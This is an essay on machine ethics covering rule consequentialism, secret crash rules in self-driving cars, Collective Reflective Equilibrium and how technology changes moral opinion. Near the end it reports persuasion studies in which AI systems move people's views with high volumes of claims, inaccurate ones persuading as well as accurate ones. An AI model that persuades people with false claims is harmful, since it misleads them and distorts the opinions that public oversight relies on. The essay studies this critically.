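The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare, whose lecture *Moral Conflicts* (1978) is about apparent clashes between duties, divided moral thinking into two levels. At the *intuitive* level, people follow simple principles from their upbringing, such as keeping promises. At the *critical* level, they work out what to do when those principles conflict, and which principles are worth teaching. Hare thought that critical thinking was utilitarian. According to the London Review of Books' review of his book *Moral Thinking* (1981), he tried to derive this from the logic of moral words, without relying on moral intuitions.

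One can accept the two levels without accepting that derivation. Hare imagined an "archangel", who always thinks critically, and a "prole", who never does. Real people need both levels, because they are often hurried, ignorant or biased. For machines, this suggests that designers should do the critical thinking in advance and give the machine the resulting rules.

Rule consequentialism holds that an act is right if it conforms to the rules that would have the best results if people generally accepted them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* quotes an early statement of the view by George Berkeley, who wrote in 1712 that the rule "is framed with respect to the good of mankind" but that our practice must follow the rule.

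Suppose a car has a rule never to drive onto the sidewalk, and one day it kills three people whom it could have saved by breaking the rule. A rule consequentialist can say that the car did the right thing. Hare would say that swerving would have been better, but that it was right to build a car that wouldn't swerve, because a car that could swerve would have killed more people overall. The engineer should build the same car on either view.

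Part of the case for rules is that agents miscalculate. Suppose a program manages a hospital's drugs and may not release one without a doctor's signature. Breaking this rule would be best in one case in 1,000. The program recognizes 95% of these exceptions, but it also mistakes 1% of ordinary cases for exceptions. Out of 100,000 cases, it will break the rule correctly 95 times and wrongly 999 times, so about 91% of its violations will be mistakes. Letting it break the rule is worthwhile only if a correct violation does over 10.5 times as much good as a mistaken one does harm.

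This argument depends on the error rate. If the program made a mistake in only one ordinary case in 10,000, it would break the rule wrongly about ten times and correctly 95 times, and it would usually be better to let it calculate. The case for strict rules therefore gets weaker as machines get better at predicting results, provided that somebody can verify the improvement.

People's errors also tend to favour themselves. Brad Hooker, a leading rule consequentialist, observes in *Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism* that most people believe the political party that would benefit them most would also be best for the country. Companies that make AI decision-makers have interests too. According to *All things equal*, a study of experts on self-driving cars, Mercedes-Benz announced that its cars would put their occupants first, and some researchers have defended such cars because higher sales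 would save lives. The argument may be correct, but it also suits a company that sells cars. Gill reports that one manufacturer quickly denied having made such a promise and said it would adopt whatever rule the law accepted.

Hooker adds that there might not be enough trust in a society of people who each tried to calculate the best act. We need firm assurances that others won't attack us, steal from us or break their promises. We need similar assurances from machines. If the hospital's program might release a patient's records whenever it calculated that this would do more good than harm, patients would have a reason to hide things from their doctors. They would have that reason even if the program never miscalculated, because they couldn't be sure that it never did.

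McDonough (1992), in *Moral Rules, Utilitarianism and Schizophrenic Moral Education*, objects that intuitive rules conflict much more often than Hare supposed, so people must constantly use critical thinking. This is a smaller problem for a self-driving car, whose engineers can find many of the conflicts in simulation and settle them beforehand, than for an AI agent that handles a company's letters, contracts and complaints. The agent's duty to be frank with one customer will regularly conflict with its duty to protect another's privacy. It can stop and ask a person, but if it has to ask every hour, it will save the company little work.

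These arguments give a consequentialist a reason to build machines with firm rules, but not necessarily the public's rules. Rule consequentialists prefer simple rules partly because each generation of children has to learn them, which takes time and effort. But engineers can copy a complicated rule into a million self-driving cars as easily as a simple one. The best rules for machines may therefore be more detailed than the ones people live by, up to the point where pedestrians and passengers can no longer predict what the machine will do.

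### Government House

Designers who think like utilitarians but build machines that follow other principles may be tempted not to explain why. Bernard Williams complained that some utilitarians would have a small elite know the true theory while everyone else followed simpler principles. He called this "Government House" utilitarianism, after the residences of British colonial governors.

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought that it could be right to do in secret what it would be wrong to recommend openly, and that a utilitarian might reasonably want most people to reject utilitarianism. A morality whose true principles are best kept from most people is called an *esoteric morality*. Sidgwick saw that if utilitarians are right to keep such a doctrine secret, they should also be discreet about saying that the secrecy is justified.

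Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defend Sidgwick's view that secrecy can make a moral difference if results are what matter. An act done in secret can have different results from the same act done openly, because nobody copies it or loses trust on hearing of it. They also give harmless-looking examples, such as a campaigner who believes that rich people ought to give away a third of their income but asks for 5% because a higher demand would put them off. Rule consequentialists reply that we have strong reasons to live by the best public rules, and that those same rules should determine what is right and wrong.

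A secret crash rule would be a much more serious deception than the campaigner's. Suppose the carmaker in the earlier example advertises rule C but secretly installs rule U. Adoption stays at 60%, and the cars save 540 lives a year instead of 480. Then somebody finds out, and adoption falls to 20%, at which U saves only 180. Each year after that, the cars save 300 fewer lives than they would have under honest use of C, which cancels five years of gains from the deception.

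People would probably find out how a car divides risk between its passengers and pedestrians. Bonnefon and colleagues imagine one car whose accidents kill two pedestrians for each passenger and another whose accidents kill seven. Nobody could tell the cars apart from a single crash, but the difference would show up in the statistics for thousands of cars. Regulators have acted on such patterns before, when they banned rigid "bull bars" on the fronts of cars because the bars disproportionately harmed pedestrians and people in other vehicles.

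But if the maker were certain never to be caught, the calculation would favour lying. Most people would think the buyers had been wronged anyway, because they risked their lives on terms they hadn't accepted. Sidgwick's kind of consequentialist can agree only if the lie does some harm. A rule consequentialist has a better answer. If makers could lie about safety whenever they were confident they wouldn't be caught, nobody could rely on any published rule.

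A maker whose car really follows rule C has no need for secrecy. It can say, "We think another rule would save more people in a crash, but too few of you would buy the car." Buyers who read this have no reason to change their minds, since the car will behave as they were told it would. Williams's objection is weak against a maker that explains itself this way, as OpenAI did when it published its reasons for having its models follow ranked instructions instead of pursuing human benefit on their own.

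Openness may also reduce sales less than makers fear, since Bonnefon and colleagues found that reading three crash dilemmas made no clear difference to people's willingness to buy a self-driving car. But the dilemmas didn't commit the car to any rule, so this finding doesn't show how people would react to learning that their own car would sacrifice them.

### Catering to prejudice

The adoption argument works equally well for a bad preference. Suppose a third rule, P, is the same as C except that the car spares pedestrians from the ethnic majority first. If this raised adoption from 60% to 65%, and the cars still prevented 80% of deaths, P would save 520 lives a year and C only 480. Someone who counted only deaths would have to choose P.

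A consequentialist can also count harms such as the minority's fear and humiliation and the encouragement P would give to prejudice elsewhere. These harms may well outweigh 40 lives a year, but it seems wrong for the minority's protection to depend on that calculation. She could also support a law against P. People who wanted a car with rule P would then have to accept a fairer one or keep driving themselves, and few would give up a safer car just because it didn't discriminate. The lost sales would therefore probably be small, but they depend on how strongly people feel and could be larger in a country with more hatred.

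A consequentialist does better to adopt a general rule against building prejudice into machines, because people who judge exceptions case by case will often judge badly. The rule protects the minority more reliably, though a deontologist will still say that this is the wrong reason to protect them.

Any limit that rests on public opinion also lapses when opinion changes. If people became willing to buy cars that minimize deaths, the reason for rule C would disappear, even for passengers who still objected. A consequentialist can welcome this, because the limit was only a concession to a practical obstacle. But a passenger who bought a car because the maker promised it would protect her will object if a software update changes the rule. The maker has good consequentialist reasons to keep that promise for cars it has already sold, since buyers would otherwise ignore its next promise, but this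 gives it no reason to offer new buyers the same terms.

### Persuasion

If buyers' opinions prevent the better rule from being adopted, a consequentialist will ask whether it would be easier to change those opinions than to accommodate them. Bonnefon and colleagues take no side on this, but point out that policymakers need to know what people find acceptable in either case. Savulescu and colleagues go beyond persuasion and say that if people won't buy the more ethical car, the state can offer incentives or even coerce them.

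In the example, persuasion would have to raise adoption of rule U from 30% to over 53.3% to do better than conforming to opinion. It would have to change what people think about the rule itself. Making people trust all self-driving cars more wouldn't be enough to justify U, because it would also increase sales of cars with rule C.

Hurst and Sintov (2022), in *Trusting autonomous vehicles as moral agents improves related policy support*, ran four studies with 3,937 Americans. In an experiment with 938 of them, they showed people messages that described self-driving cars or their manufacturers as having more or less integrity and competence. Messages that led people to see more integrity in the technology made them more willing to use the cars and to support policies that favour the cars. But the experiment compared high-integrity messages with low-integrity ones, so part of the difference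 may come from the low-integrity messages putting people off. It also tested trust in the cars generally, which would help whether the cars followed a consequentialist or a non-consequentialist rule.

A message can raise people's opinion of a car's integrity without any change in the car. This informs people if the praise is accurate, but otherwise the maker is again deceiving them, with the same risk of discovery. To persuade people honestly, the maker has to give them reasons to prefer the rule itself.

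One honest way to change people's minds is to remind them that they are also pedestrians. Takaguchi and colleagues found that when participants imagined having young relatives who often rode in the car, the share of British participants choosing a car that saves its occupants rose from 23% to 57%. When they imagined relatives who often walked, half chose to save pedestrians. Neither group considered both risks. *How Perspective-Taking Accessibility Alters Moral Judgments and Consumer Purchasing Behavior*, an article on self-driving cars, reports that considering both perspectives, with an even chance of being passenger or pedestrian, affects people's moral judgments and what they would buy. Someone who came to prefer rule U this way would have changed her mind for a relevant reason.

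A government could also subsidize cars that save the greater number. Takaguchi and colleagues estimated from the prices people would accept that about £4,000 per car might persuade Japanese buyers to choose these over cars that save pedestrians. The government could instead spend that money on guardrails and crosswalks, which would save lives whichever rule the cars followed.

Changing liability law might do more than persuasion or concessions on the crash rule. Kim's respondents cared about who would be held responsible for a crash, and a government could make manufacturers responsible without asking anyone to give up a moral belief.

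## Testing public opinion against ethical theory before using it

A carmaker can give buyers the crash rule they want, or try to change their minds, without asking whether the buyers are right. Savulescu and colleagues think policymakers should ask whether the public is right before using survey results. Their method, "Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice" (CREP), is the main attempt at a middle course between obeying public opinion and ignoring it.

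The method adapts one that John Rawls described for individuals, explained in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*. A person starts from her considered judgments and looks for general principles that would explain them. When a principle conflicts with a judgment, she revises whichever seems less credible on reflection, and she continues until they agree, a state called reflective equilibrium. For example, a woman may believe that a hospital should always treat whichever patient would live longest, but also that it would be wrong to turn a man away because another patient would live a week longer. She might keep the judgment and change the principle so that only large differences count, then test the new principle on other cases. The equilibrium is *wide* if she has also considered rival principles, the arguments for them and relevant theories from other fields.

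### The procedure

People who start from different judgments may reach different equilibria, which is a problem for anyone who has to make one policy for all of them. Savulescu and colleagues therefore take the judgments from the public and aim only at a policy, not at a complete moral theory. The people who examine the judgments are policymakers, ethicists, lawyers, scientists and some members of the public. They work in four steps:

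1. Gather opinions through surveys, focus groups and citizens' juries, along with the views of experts.
2. Screen them. Discard answers that depend on mood, wording or the order of the questions, and check that respondents understood the question, had time to think and represent the population.
3. Compare what remains with several ethical theories, and with more specific principles and professional guidelines.
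4. Give more weight in policy to a preference the more of these support it.

Screening must also account for the gap between what people say and what they do. Savulescu and colleagues cite a survey in which fewer than 45% of pregnant women said they would end a pregnancy after a diagnosis of Down syndrome, although over 90% of women who receive that diagnosis do. They would trust behaviour more than surveys. But the two figures describe different women, and those who would never end a pregnancy may be less likely to take the test. Behaviour can also be a worse guide to what people think is right. Someone who believes that cars should minimize deaths but buys one that protects her may have given in to self-interest.

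For the third step, policymakers could use either the theories most popular with the public or the ones philosophers still take seriously after decades of criticism. Savulescu and colleagues prefer the philosophers' theories, but would not rely on any that bear no relation to public views. They argue that a policy that fits several theories can be justified to more people and is safer when nobody knows which theory is true.

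Public opinion should count for little when ethical theories agree and for much more when they reasonably disagree. Speed limits show why this is plausible. In *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics*, Savulescu (2025) notes that the limit is 90 kilometres per hour in Singapore and 130 in France. The right limit depends partly on the roads and partly on how much safety matters compared with the environment and economic efficiency. No ethical theory gives an exact answer, so the people who use the roads have a good claim to choose.

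### Four preferences about cars

Savulescu and colleagues tried the method on three preferences from the Moral Machine: saving more people, saving the young, and saving women. They also tried it on a preference for saving people without disabilities, which the website had not tested but which Savulescu and others had found in a survey about intensive care.

They decided that the Moral Machine data passed the screening. Young, educated men were overrepresented, but thousands of other people had also answered, and no demographic factor reversed any of the preferences. Visitors who relied on written descriptions gave the same answers as those who relied on pictures.

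This was too lenient, because comparing groups of visitors can't reveal an error that the website's format caused in all of them. Given Bigman and Gray's results, the format probably produced the preference for women, which is the kind of error the second step should catch.

The third step compared the preferences with three theories. The strict Kantian view treats everyone's dignity as equal and forbids sacrificing some people's rights for the good of others. Utilitarians save whoever will have the most well-being. The contractualist view is a simplified version of Rawls's, with the potential victims behind the veil of ignorance.

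| Preference for saving | Strict Kantian view | Utilitarianism | Contractualism | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More people | Against | For | For | Survives |
| The young | Against | For | Probably for, if the gap is large | Survives in part |
| Women | Against | Against | Against | Fails |
| People without disabilities | Against | Depends on how disability affects well-being | For, if the disability is severe | Unresolved |

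The preference for saving more people is easy to defend ethically. If one person is in one lifeboat and five are in another, a rule of saving the five gives someone who doesn't know which of the six she is a five in six chance of living. The philosopher John Taurek suggested tossing a coin, so that all six have an equal chance. Only two of the 109 people in the intensive care survey wanted to do that.

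How age should count is less clear. Utilitarians favour the young because they have more life ahead of them, and contractualists probably would too. But when asked which of two infants to save, survey participants tended to prefer a coin toss if one would live to 40 and the other to 41. Savulescu and colleagues suggest that a car might save a ten-year-old over an 80-year-old, but perhaps not over a 20-year-old.

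Savulescu and colleagues reject the preference for women because none of the theories supports it. Utilitarianism rules it out less firmly than the table implies, since women live longer on average. They treat the future value of men's and women's lives as broadly equal, which is sensible if small differences don't matter, but a strict utilitarian thinks they do.

The preference for saving people without disabilities depends on the disputed claim that disability makes life worse. Most people, including doctors, are bad at predicting how they would feel if disabled, and many disabled people say they are very satisfied with their lives. If blindness doesn't make a life worse, a utilitarian has no reason to save a sighted person first. Savulescu and colleagues think that only severe conditions, such as permanent unconsciousness, might be relevant.

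### Who does the screening

The disability example also shows how screeners could remove an opinion they dislike. Savulescu and colleagues say that people who regard disability as a mere difference would see the preference as prejudice, and that it should perhaps be screened out before it is compared with theories. Someone who regards disability as a disadvantage would let the preference through. The result would then depend on the screener's own view of the question the procedure is supposed to answer.

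Their defence is that screening need not rely on disputed moral claims. If people's answers change with the order of the questions, the answers are inconsistent whichever moral theory is true, and nobody in the debate disputes that a victim's skin colour is irrelevant. This is a good reply, but it doesn't cover disability. A screener who kept to undisputed claims would have to pass the preference about disability on to the third step, where others could see the arguments for rejecting it. Screeners should do the same with any preference that people disagree about calling a prejudice.

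Philosophers have a similar dispute about Rawls's original method. He suggested leaving out judgments that people make hesitantly, but critics argue that this could make the result worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone with far-right commitments who also feels, without much confidence, that equality has some appeal. If he discards that feeling at the start, he removes something that might have changed his mind.

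*A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2022) would have the affected parties do the reflection themselves. They would compare their intuitions with ethical principles and with technical and legal facts, then adjust the system until everyone could endorse its benefits and risks without an unpalatable compromise. To limit self-interest, they could imagine not knowing their own position in society. This takes the screening away from experts, but it lets one stubborn participant block an agreement, and a company can't include everyone its system affects, such as every pedestrian. CREP allows citizens' juries, but policymakers deliberate after them and decide the final recommendation.

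Baderin (2017) argues in *Reflective Equilibrium* that philosophers tend to see cases in the light of principles they already hold, so the public's judgments about cases are a fairer test of those principles. She would still leave the principles, and the work of reconciling them with the judgments, to philosophers. Her argument is weakest for car crashes, if Königs is right that people's verdicts on such cases are erratic. It is stronger for loans or hospital waiting lists, where people's judgments have not proved erratic.

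### When the theories disagree

Savulescu and colleagues admit that they have no "ready recipe" for handling a widespread intuition that some theories support and others reject. One of their suggestions is to give more weight to the theories that best capture the public's views. But this counts the same opinion twice. If policymakers give utilitarianism extra weight because the public also wants to save the young, they can't then cite utilitarianism as a further reason to save the young. Norman Daniels, who developed Rawls's method, proposed an *independence constraint* to prevent this kind of circularity. It requires a background theory to rest on different judgments from the ones it is used to support. Policymakers could meet this requirement by weighting theories according to how well they match the public's views on unrelated questions, such as when people may break promises.

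Four years later, Savulescu still found it "not exactly clear" whether to revise the theory or the intuition in such a conflict. His discussion of scarce ventilators during the pandemic shows that the result of the test can depend heavily on which theories are included. Utilitarians and contractualists would save a 20-year-old before a 60-year-old. John Harris's "fair innings" view gives everyone an equal claim until about 70, and a strict Kantian would also treat the two patients equally, so the four theories split evenly.

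Policymakers can also expand the list of ethical theories to fit the public's answer. In a survey, people wanted to save a 35-year-old rather than a 50-year-old even if each would live another 20 years. Utilitarianism doesn't support that preference, but Savulescu suggests that the younger patient deserves more because she has lived fewer years. He may be right. But anyone who keeps adding theories will eventually find one that supports almost any popular preference, so policymakers should settle the list before they see the survey results.

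Savulescu and Dominic Wilkinson produced a procedure for allocating ventilators. The compulsory first step is to consider how much a ventilator would raise each patient's chance of survival and how long the patient would need it. If ten patients each have an 80% chance of survival with a ventilator and ten others have a 20% chance, treating the first ten saves eight people instead of two. Later steps are optional and may use a lottery or take account of quality of life or age. Savulescu says they did not try to make theories and public values cohere, so the procedure isn't a full trial of his method.

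Someone also has to decide which disagreements are reasonable, and in doing so decides how much the public's opinion will count. Savulescu and colleagues dismiss Taurek's coin toss partly because few people or theories support it, but they treat disability as open to further deliberation, and both decisions seem sensible.

### What agreement among theories is worth

Agreement among theories is better evidence if they reach the same answer for different reasons. In the car example, two of the three theories rely on similar reasons, because simplified contractualism follows Harsanyi's reasoning, which leads almost directly to utilitarianism. Rawls's own maximin rule would favour neither lifeboat, because someone dies either way.

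A harder test is the case of a surgeon who would kill one man for his organs to save five. Counting lives favours killing him, and so does simplified contractualism, for the same reason as in the lifeboat case. Only the Kantian view forbids it. Savulescu and colleagues say that policymakers should dismiss even a popular intuition if most reasonable theories reject it. Applied mechanically to these three theories, their procedure would lead policymakers to ignore the public's horror at the surgeon.

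Savulescu rejects that result, calling pure utilitarianism absurd because it would require taking organs from healthy people. He could add that the third step also includes professional guidelines, which forbid killing patients, and that people would avoid such a hospital. But to call the result absurd is to trust the judgment against killing the man more than any theory that permits it. Rawls's method lets such a judgment overturn a theory. CREP has no step for this because it doesn't try to revise theories. This gap is serious because people distrust consequentialist agents most when those agents would use one person as a means of saving others.

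Theories that reach the same answer for different reasons may still share a mistake, because philosophers develop them partly to fit their own intuitions. Savulescu and colleagues suggest that future generations may see our preference for humans over animals as a prejudice. Kantians and contractualists have traditionally given animals little moral standing, so that preference would probably pass the test today.

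Agreement may make a policy more legitimate even if it doesn't show that the policy is right. The political theorist Benjamin Gregg thinks that decisions in bioethics can't be "correct", only "procedurally legitimate", and would combine expert committees with public deliberation. Savulescu and colleagues want their policies to be both justified and legitimate. But Rawls hoped for an overlapping consensus among the moral and religious views that citizens actually hold. A Muslim pedestrian doesn't gain a reason to accept a crash rule because Kantians and utilitarians both accept it. To show that the rule is legitimate, policymakers would need to compare it with the public's own principles, the option that Savulescu and colleagues ranked second. A further difficulty, according to Baderin, is that political agreement often depends on leaving deeper divisions alone, whereas reflective equilibrium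 brings them into the open.

### Whether opinion still constrains design

Policymakers who use CREP can recommend a rule that most ethical theories support even if the public objects, and must reject one that most theories oppose even if the public favors it. Public opinion is decisive only where the theories are divided. For self-driving cars, that would give the public of each country a strong say over rules about age but none over rules about gender.

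The public can have real power even if that power is limited, just as voters still govern themselves in most matters when a constitutional court strikes down discriminatory laws. However, judges apply a constitution that was public before the case began, while the deliberators in CREP choose which theories to apply. The public does get another say afterwards, because CREP produces a proposal for the democratic process. A legislature can reject it, and no one can screen the legislature's votes against ethical theory.

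*Assessing Risk Thresholds in Controlled Human Infection Models (CHIM)* (Nord‐Bronzyk, Young and colleagues, 2026) describes surveys in which Grimwade and colleagues applied CREP to trials that deliberately infect volunteers. They asked experts and British citizens whether volunteers should be allowed to take various risks. At every level of risk, the public was less willing than the experts to allow it, so a committee that consulted only experts would probably have set a higher limit. But the surveys didn't reveal a clear maximum that the public would accept. Nord‐Bronzyk and her colleagues, who include Savulescu, call the existing arguments for CREP "not conclusive" and point out that choosing any method for setting the limit is itself a moral choice.

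*Unpacking the Ethical Value Alignment in Big Models* (2023) proposes something similar for training language models, in which high-priority ethical principles would control the biases in data from users. *The relationship between professional and general ethics in generative AI* (2026) warns against treating such training as reflective equilibrium. Training optimizes a model for an objective its developers have already specified, whereas reflective equilibrium can change the principles themselves. If the developers never reconsider their principles in light of users' judgments, those judgments can shape the model's behaviour only within limits that users did not help set.

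Singapore is now funding research on the collective method. A job notice that Bauer (2026) posted in June describes a national programme, Collective Reflective Equilibrium for Science Translation, which Savulescu co-leads. Its four subjects are AI, pandemics, precision medicine and healthy ageing.

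## Whether designers should lead or follow moral opinion

Policymakers who test public judgments against ethical theories still have to decide when to collect those judgments. People's moral views change, and machines already in use may help change them. A designer who waits for public approval may be waiting for a view that people will form only after living with her product, but if she releases it first, the product itself may cause the approval that follows.

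### How technology changes moral opinion

*Technomoral change* is change in moral norms caused by new technology. In *Nanotechnology and Technomoral Change*, the philosopher Tsjalling Swierstra (2013) explains how it happens. People mostly follow moral routines without thinking about them. When a new technology makes a routine easy to evade, or reveals consequences nobody knew about, people start to argue about the routine and may settle on a different one. When Swierstra was young, for example, polite hosts offered their guests cigarettes. After researchers used X-rays and computers to link smoking to cancer, the offer became shocking.

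Swierstra compares morality to a force field in which norms pull against one another, and technology can change how hard each pulls. Early transplant surgeons needed organs from bodies that had not completely stopped working, but under the existing definition of death, that would have meant taking vital organs from living people. Within a few years a new definition, brain death, made the operations acceptable. *Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change* argues that concepts like brain death shape how technology affects morality, which gives the people who define those concepts considerable influence.

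*Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change* (Danaher and Sætra, 2023) lists six ways technology alters moral beliefs and practices. The examples in the table apply them to self-driving cars.

| Mechanism | Example |
|---|---|
| Adding options | A blind man can travel alone, so his neighbours no longer feel obliged to drive him |
| Changing the costs of decisions | Driving home drunk seems less excusable when a car could have done the driving |
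| Enabling new relationships | A lonely passenger comes to treat the car's voice assistant as a companion |
| Changing burdens and expectations within relationships | Parents feel they ought to send the car for a teenager who is out late |
| Changing the balance of power | A manufacturer, not a driver, decides how much room to give a cyclist |
| Changing perception | People come to see a road death as a product defect, not as bad luck |

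All six concern what people believe, and Danaher and Sætra leave open whether moral truth ever changes. Van de Poel (2022), in *Understanding value change*, likewise separates explaining why a society's values changed from judging whether the change was an improvement. The change could be progress, regress, morally neutral, or something nobody can yet judge. He suggests that a change in values may be justified if it follows from new information or experience. By that test, people who approve of self-driving cars because they have seen them stop reliably for wheelchair users have a better reason for changing their minds than people who have only grown used to the cars.

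### The contraceptive pill

The pill is the standard example of a technology that changed people's morals. According to Swierstra, Dutch sexual morality was conservative before the pill was introduced. Sex belonged in marriage, and abortion was a crime. In the following decades, people abandoned most of these norms. Van de Poel reports that 40% of Dutch women used the pill by 1976.

The pill did not cause the sexual revolution alone. Condoms had existed since the Middle Ages without causing one, and people's private values had already begun to shift when the pill arrived in about 1963. Van de Poel thinks it mattered especially that the pill was more reliable than older contraceptives and less of a taboo than condoms. Family doctors had been reluctant to prescribe the older contraceptives because these often failed, and the doctors did not want to contribute to more abortions. The pill was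 so reliable that the same worry became a reason to prescribe it. It was less of a taboo because a woman took it every day whether or not she planned to have sex, and some women took it for medical reasons.

Here moral approval followed use, but it is unclear how much of the approval the use produced. Van de Poel gives the share of women who took the pill (40%) but no polls from before and after its introduction. He also doubts that all of those women wanted looser sexual morals, so the figure measures use rather than approval.

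People who promote a technology often say that the public will get used to it, as it got used to trains, vaccination and in vitro fertilization. Swierstra calls this the "argument of habituation" and objects that it treats morality as something that can only adapt. The argument also relies on selected examples. People did not get used to poison gas after the First World War, and governments agreed in 1925 to prohibit its use in war. *Pistols, pills, pork and ploughs*, a study of four episodes of radical moral change, found that technology contributed through several different mechanisms, so the history of one technology is a poor basis for predicting the effects of the next.

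Robotaxis now carry passengers in several cities, so researchers could measure how living with a technology changes moral opinion, which the history of the pill cannot show. They could compare similar cities. Comparing riders with other people would prove little, because those who already like the cars will ride first. Suppose 40% of people in each of two cities approve of the rule the cars follow in a crash, and only one city then gets the cars. Two years later, approval is 60% in that city and 45% in the other. Something else, such as national news, probably caused five points of the rise, and living with the cars caused about 15. The researchers would still have to find out whether people had learned something or had only got used to the cars.

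### When the system shapes the opinion

Public opinion is harder to use as a limit on design if designs can change that opinion. Suppose a law prohibits any crash rule that most people reject, but a carmaker gets an exemption and sells a million cars with such a rule. Five years later, 60% of people accept it. The rule now satisfies the law, but perhaps only because of the exemption. A company that expects this has little reason to take the limit seriously.

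A company with a chatbot can influence opinion more directly, because people discuss moral and political questions with it. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured how much such conversations can change people's views. In three of their four experiments, people rated their agreement with a position on a British policy issue from 0 to 100, before and after exchanging messages with a human or an AI that argued for it. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

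In the first two experiments, AI systems moved people by an average of 13.9 points. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them by 8.3 points, or 9.7 after about eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them. The AI's advantage seems to have come from volume. It wrote almost 300 words per message and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited its messages to human length and speed, it made about 12 claims and did no better than the coached debaters.

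The participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of opinion, and people who heard a higher share of inaccurate claims were hardly more likely to think that their partner had made things up. By van de Poel's test, a change of opinion based on false information is unjustified, but the people whose opinions had changed could not have told a regulator that the information was false.

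Most of the effect faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted 2,782 participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. One conversation therefore does little lasting harm to public opinion. But people who use a chatbot every week may have the same conversation many times, and the experiments did not test whether the effects add up. They also covered policy issues, and people might hold moral convictions more firmly.

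Landes and colleagues did test moral questions, using everyday dilemmas such as the promised laptop, and measured how far a system's advice moved people. In the second experiment, participants answered before and after reading the advice. Among those whose system had given sensible answers earlier, selfish advice moved people about 18 points towards the selfish option on a 100-point scale, and altruistic advice moved them about six points the other way. In the third experiment, which had 663 participants, a recommendation with no reasons moved people about seven points towards the selfish option. These effects were immediate and may fade, as Hackenburg's did.

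Those experiments also showed that people can think an AI less reliable than a human and still be just as influenced by it, so their distrust doesn't protect their opinions. A survey could find that most people distrust a company's chatbot and that most agree with the company's view, partly because the chatbot recommended it.

### Answers that change when people are asked again

Some answers to moral questions change even when nobody has tried to influence them. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) showed people pairs of fictional patients and asked which should get the only available kidney. Participants completed up to ten sessions over two weeks, each with 60 pairs. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their features in a different order.

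In the larger of two studies, with 82 participants, people almost always made the same choice each time they saw one of the three pairs of patients on which nearly everybody agreed. On the three controversial pairs, they made their usual choice between 86% and 88% of the time. Answers were less stable when people found the decision difficult.

Boerstler and colleagues measured instability only in individuals' answers, but we can calculate its effect on a poll. Suppose 60% of people usually favour rule A, 40% usually favour rule B, and everyone gives the opposite of their usual answer 14% of the time. A poll will show about 57% for A and 43% for B, so this kind of instability shrinks a majority without reversing it. But suppose A's supporters change their answer 20% of the time because they find the question hard, while B's supporters never do. The poll will then show 48% for A and 52% for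 B. A regulator who mistakes this for a change in the public's values will change the rule even though those values have stayed the same.

Some changes in moral opinion come from reflection rather than noise. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) reports interviews in which people explained their choices between kidney patients. When the interviewer asked for their reasons, some changed their minds about whether it mattered that a patient had dependents. One had said that a patient's working hours shouldn't matter, then began to count them as a sign of quality of life after the transplant. Considered judgment requires this kind of reflection, so a regulator should trust a change more if people can say what changed their minds and still agree with it when asked again.

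### The case for leading

The best argument for leading is that majorities have often been wrong, and waiting for them to change has prolonged injustice. In 1967, the United States Supreme Court struck down state laws against interracial marriage although most Americans still disapproved of such marriages. If the justices had waited for majority approval, thousands of couples would have suffered for decades because of other people's prejudice. The same argument supports a designer whose kidney program ignores race in a racist region.

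A norm can also be less popular than it looks. Van de Poel describes *pluralistic ignorance*, a term he takes from the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri for cases where people follow a norm they privately reject because each believes the others support it. In several African countries, for example, surveys find that female genital cutting is more common than support for it. Suppose all the doctors at a hospital move well-connected patients up the waiting list because each thinks the others expect it, though most privately object. A program that ignored connections would break the local norm but give most of the doctors what they want. Savulescu and colleagues would trust behaviour more than surveys, but here the behaviour is misleading and an anonymous survey would be a better guide.

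Designers who follow moral opinion also influence it. If a carmaker programs its cars to spare executives before homeless people because survey respondents favoured it, all road users will live with machines that treat homeless people as worth less, and some will come to find this normal. The carmaker will have strengthened a prejudice it meant only to respect. Swierstra notes that both promoters and opponents of a new technology usually judge it by current morality, and few ask whether that morality might need to change.

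### The case for following

The history of moral progress is less helpful to designers than it seems. Most of the reformers we admire tried to persuade people. Abolitionists published newspapers, gave speeches and petitioned legislatures, and their opponents could answer them. A designer can build her moral view into a million cars without persuading anybody, and many people won't know that the cars follow a rule.

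The Supreme Court also imposed its decision without persuading the majority, but it published its reasons and applied a constitution that others had adopted and the public could amend. A designer usually holds no office that entitles her to decide, and nobody can vote to overturn her decision unless a legislature takes up the matter.

Some reformers rightly acted in secret, such as the people who broke the law to hide fugitive slaves, but they were refusing to take part in a wrong. A programmer who refuses to write software that ranks patients by race is doing the same, and she needs nobody's permission. But if she made every car in the country sacrifice its passenger, she would be imposing a rule on people who reasonably disagree with it. The difference between refusing and imposing is less clear when a company is the only supplier, since its refusal may leave people with no alternative.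 Even so, it explains why designers have more freedom to lead when they are keeping a prejudice out of a machine than when they are settling a reasonable disagreement.

The majority's mistakes also don't show that the designer is right. Suppose the majority and a designer who judges independently are each right about 80% of yes-or-no moral questions. In 100 questions they will disagree on 32, on average, and each will be right on 16 of those. If she is right only 70% of the time, they will disagree on 38, and she will be right on only 14. She should overrule the majority only if she has good reason to think she is the better judge of the question at hand.

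People who feel ahead of their time tend to remember the reformers who turned out to be right, but reformers who led moral opinion have also been wrong. In the early twentieth century, many American scientists and reformers thought it enlightened to sterilize people they considered unfit, and many states passed laws that allowed it.

### Rules between leading and following

A company that wants to lead moral opinion can act more like a reformer by arguing for its rule in public before building it into anything. It would publish the rule, say whom it disadvantages, and answer objections while it could still change the rule. A carmaker that thinks cars should minimize deaths would have to defend that rule to its future passengers.

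The company shouldn't use its own chatbot to make the case. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the firms that build persuasive systems could gain power by deciding which positions those systems argue for. Opponents can check the company's claims in a public debate, but a person in a private chat has to check 37 claims by herself. If the company does use a chatbot, it could have the chatbot present the opposing case too, at a length people can follow.

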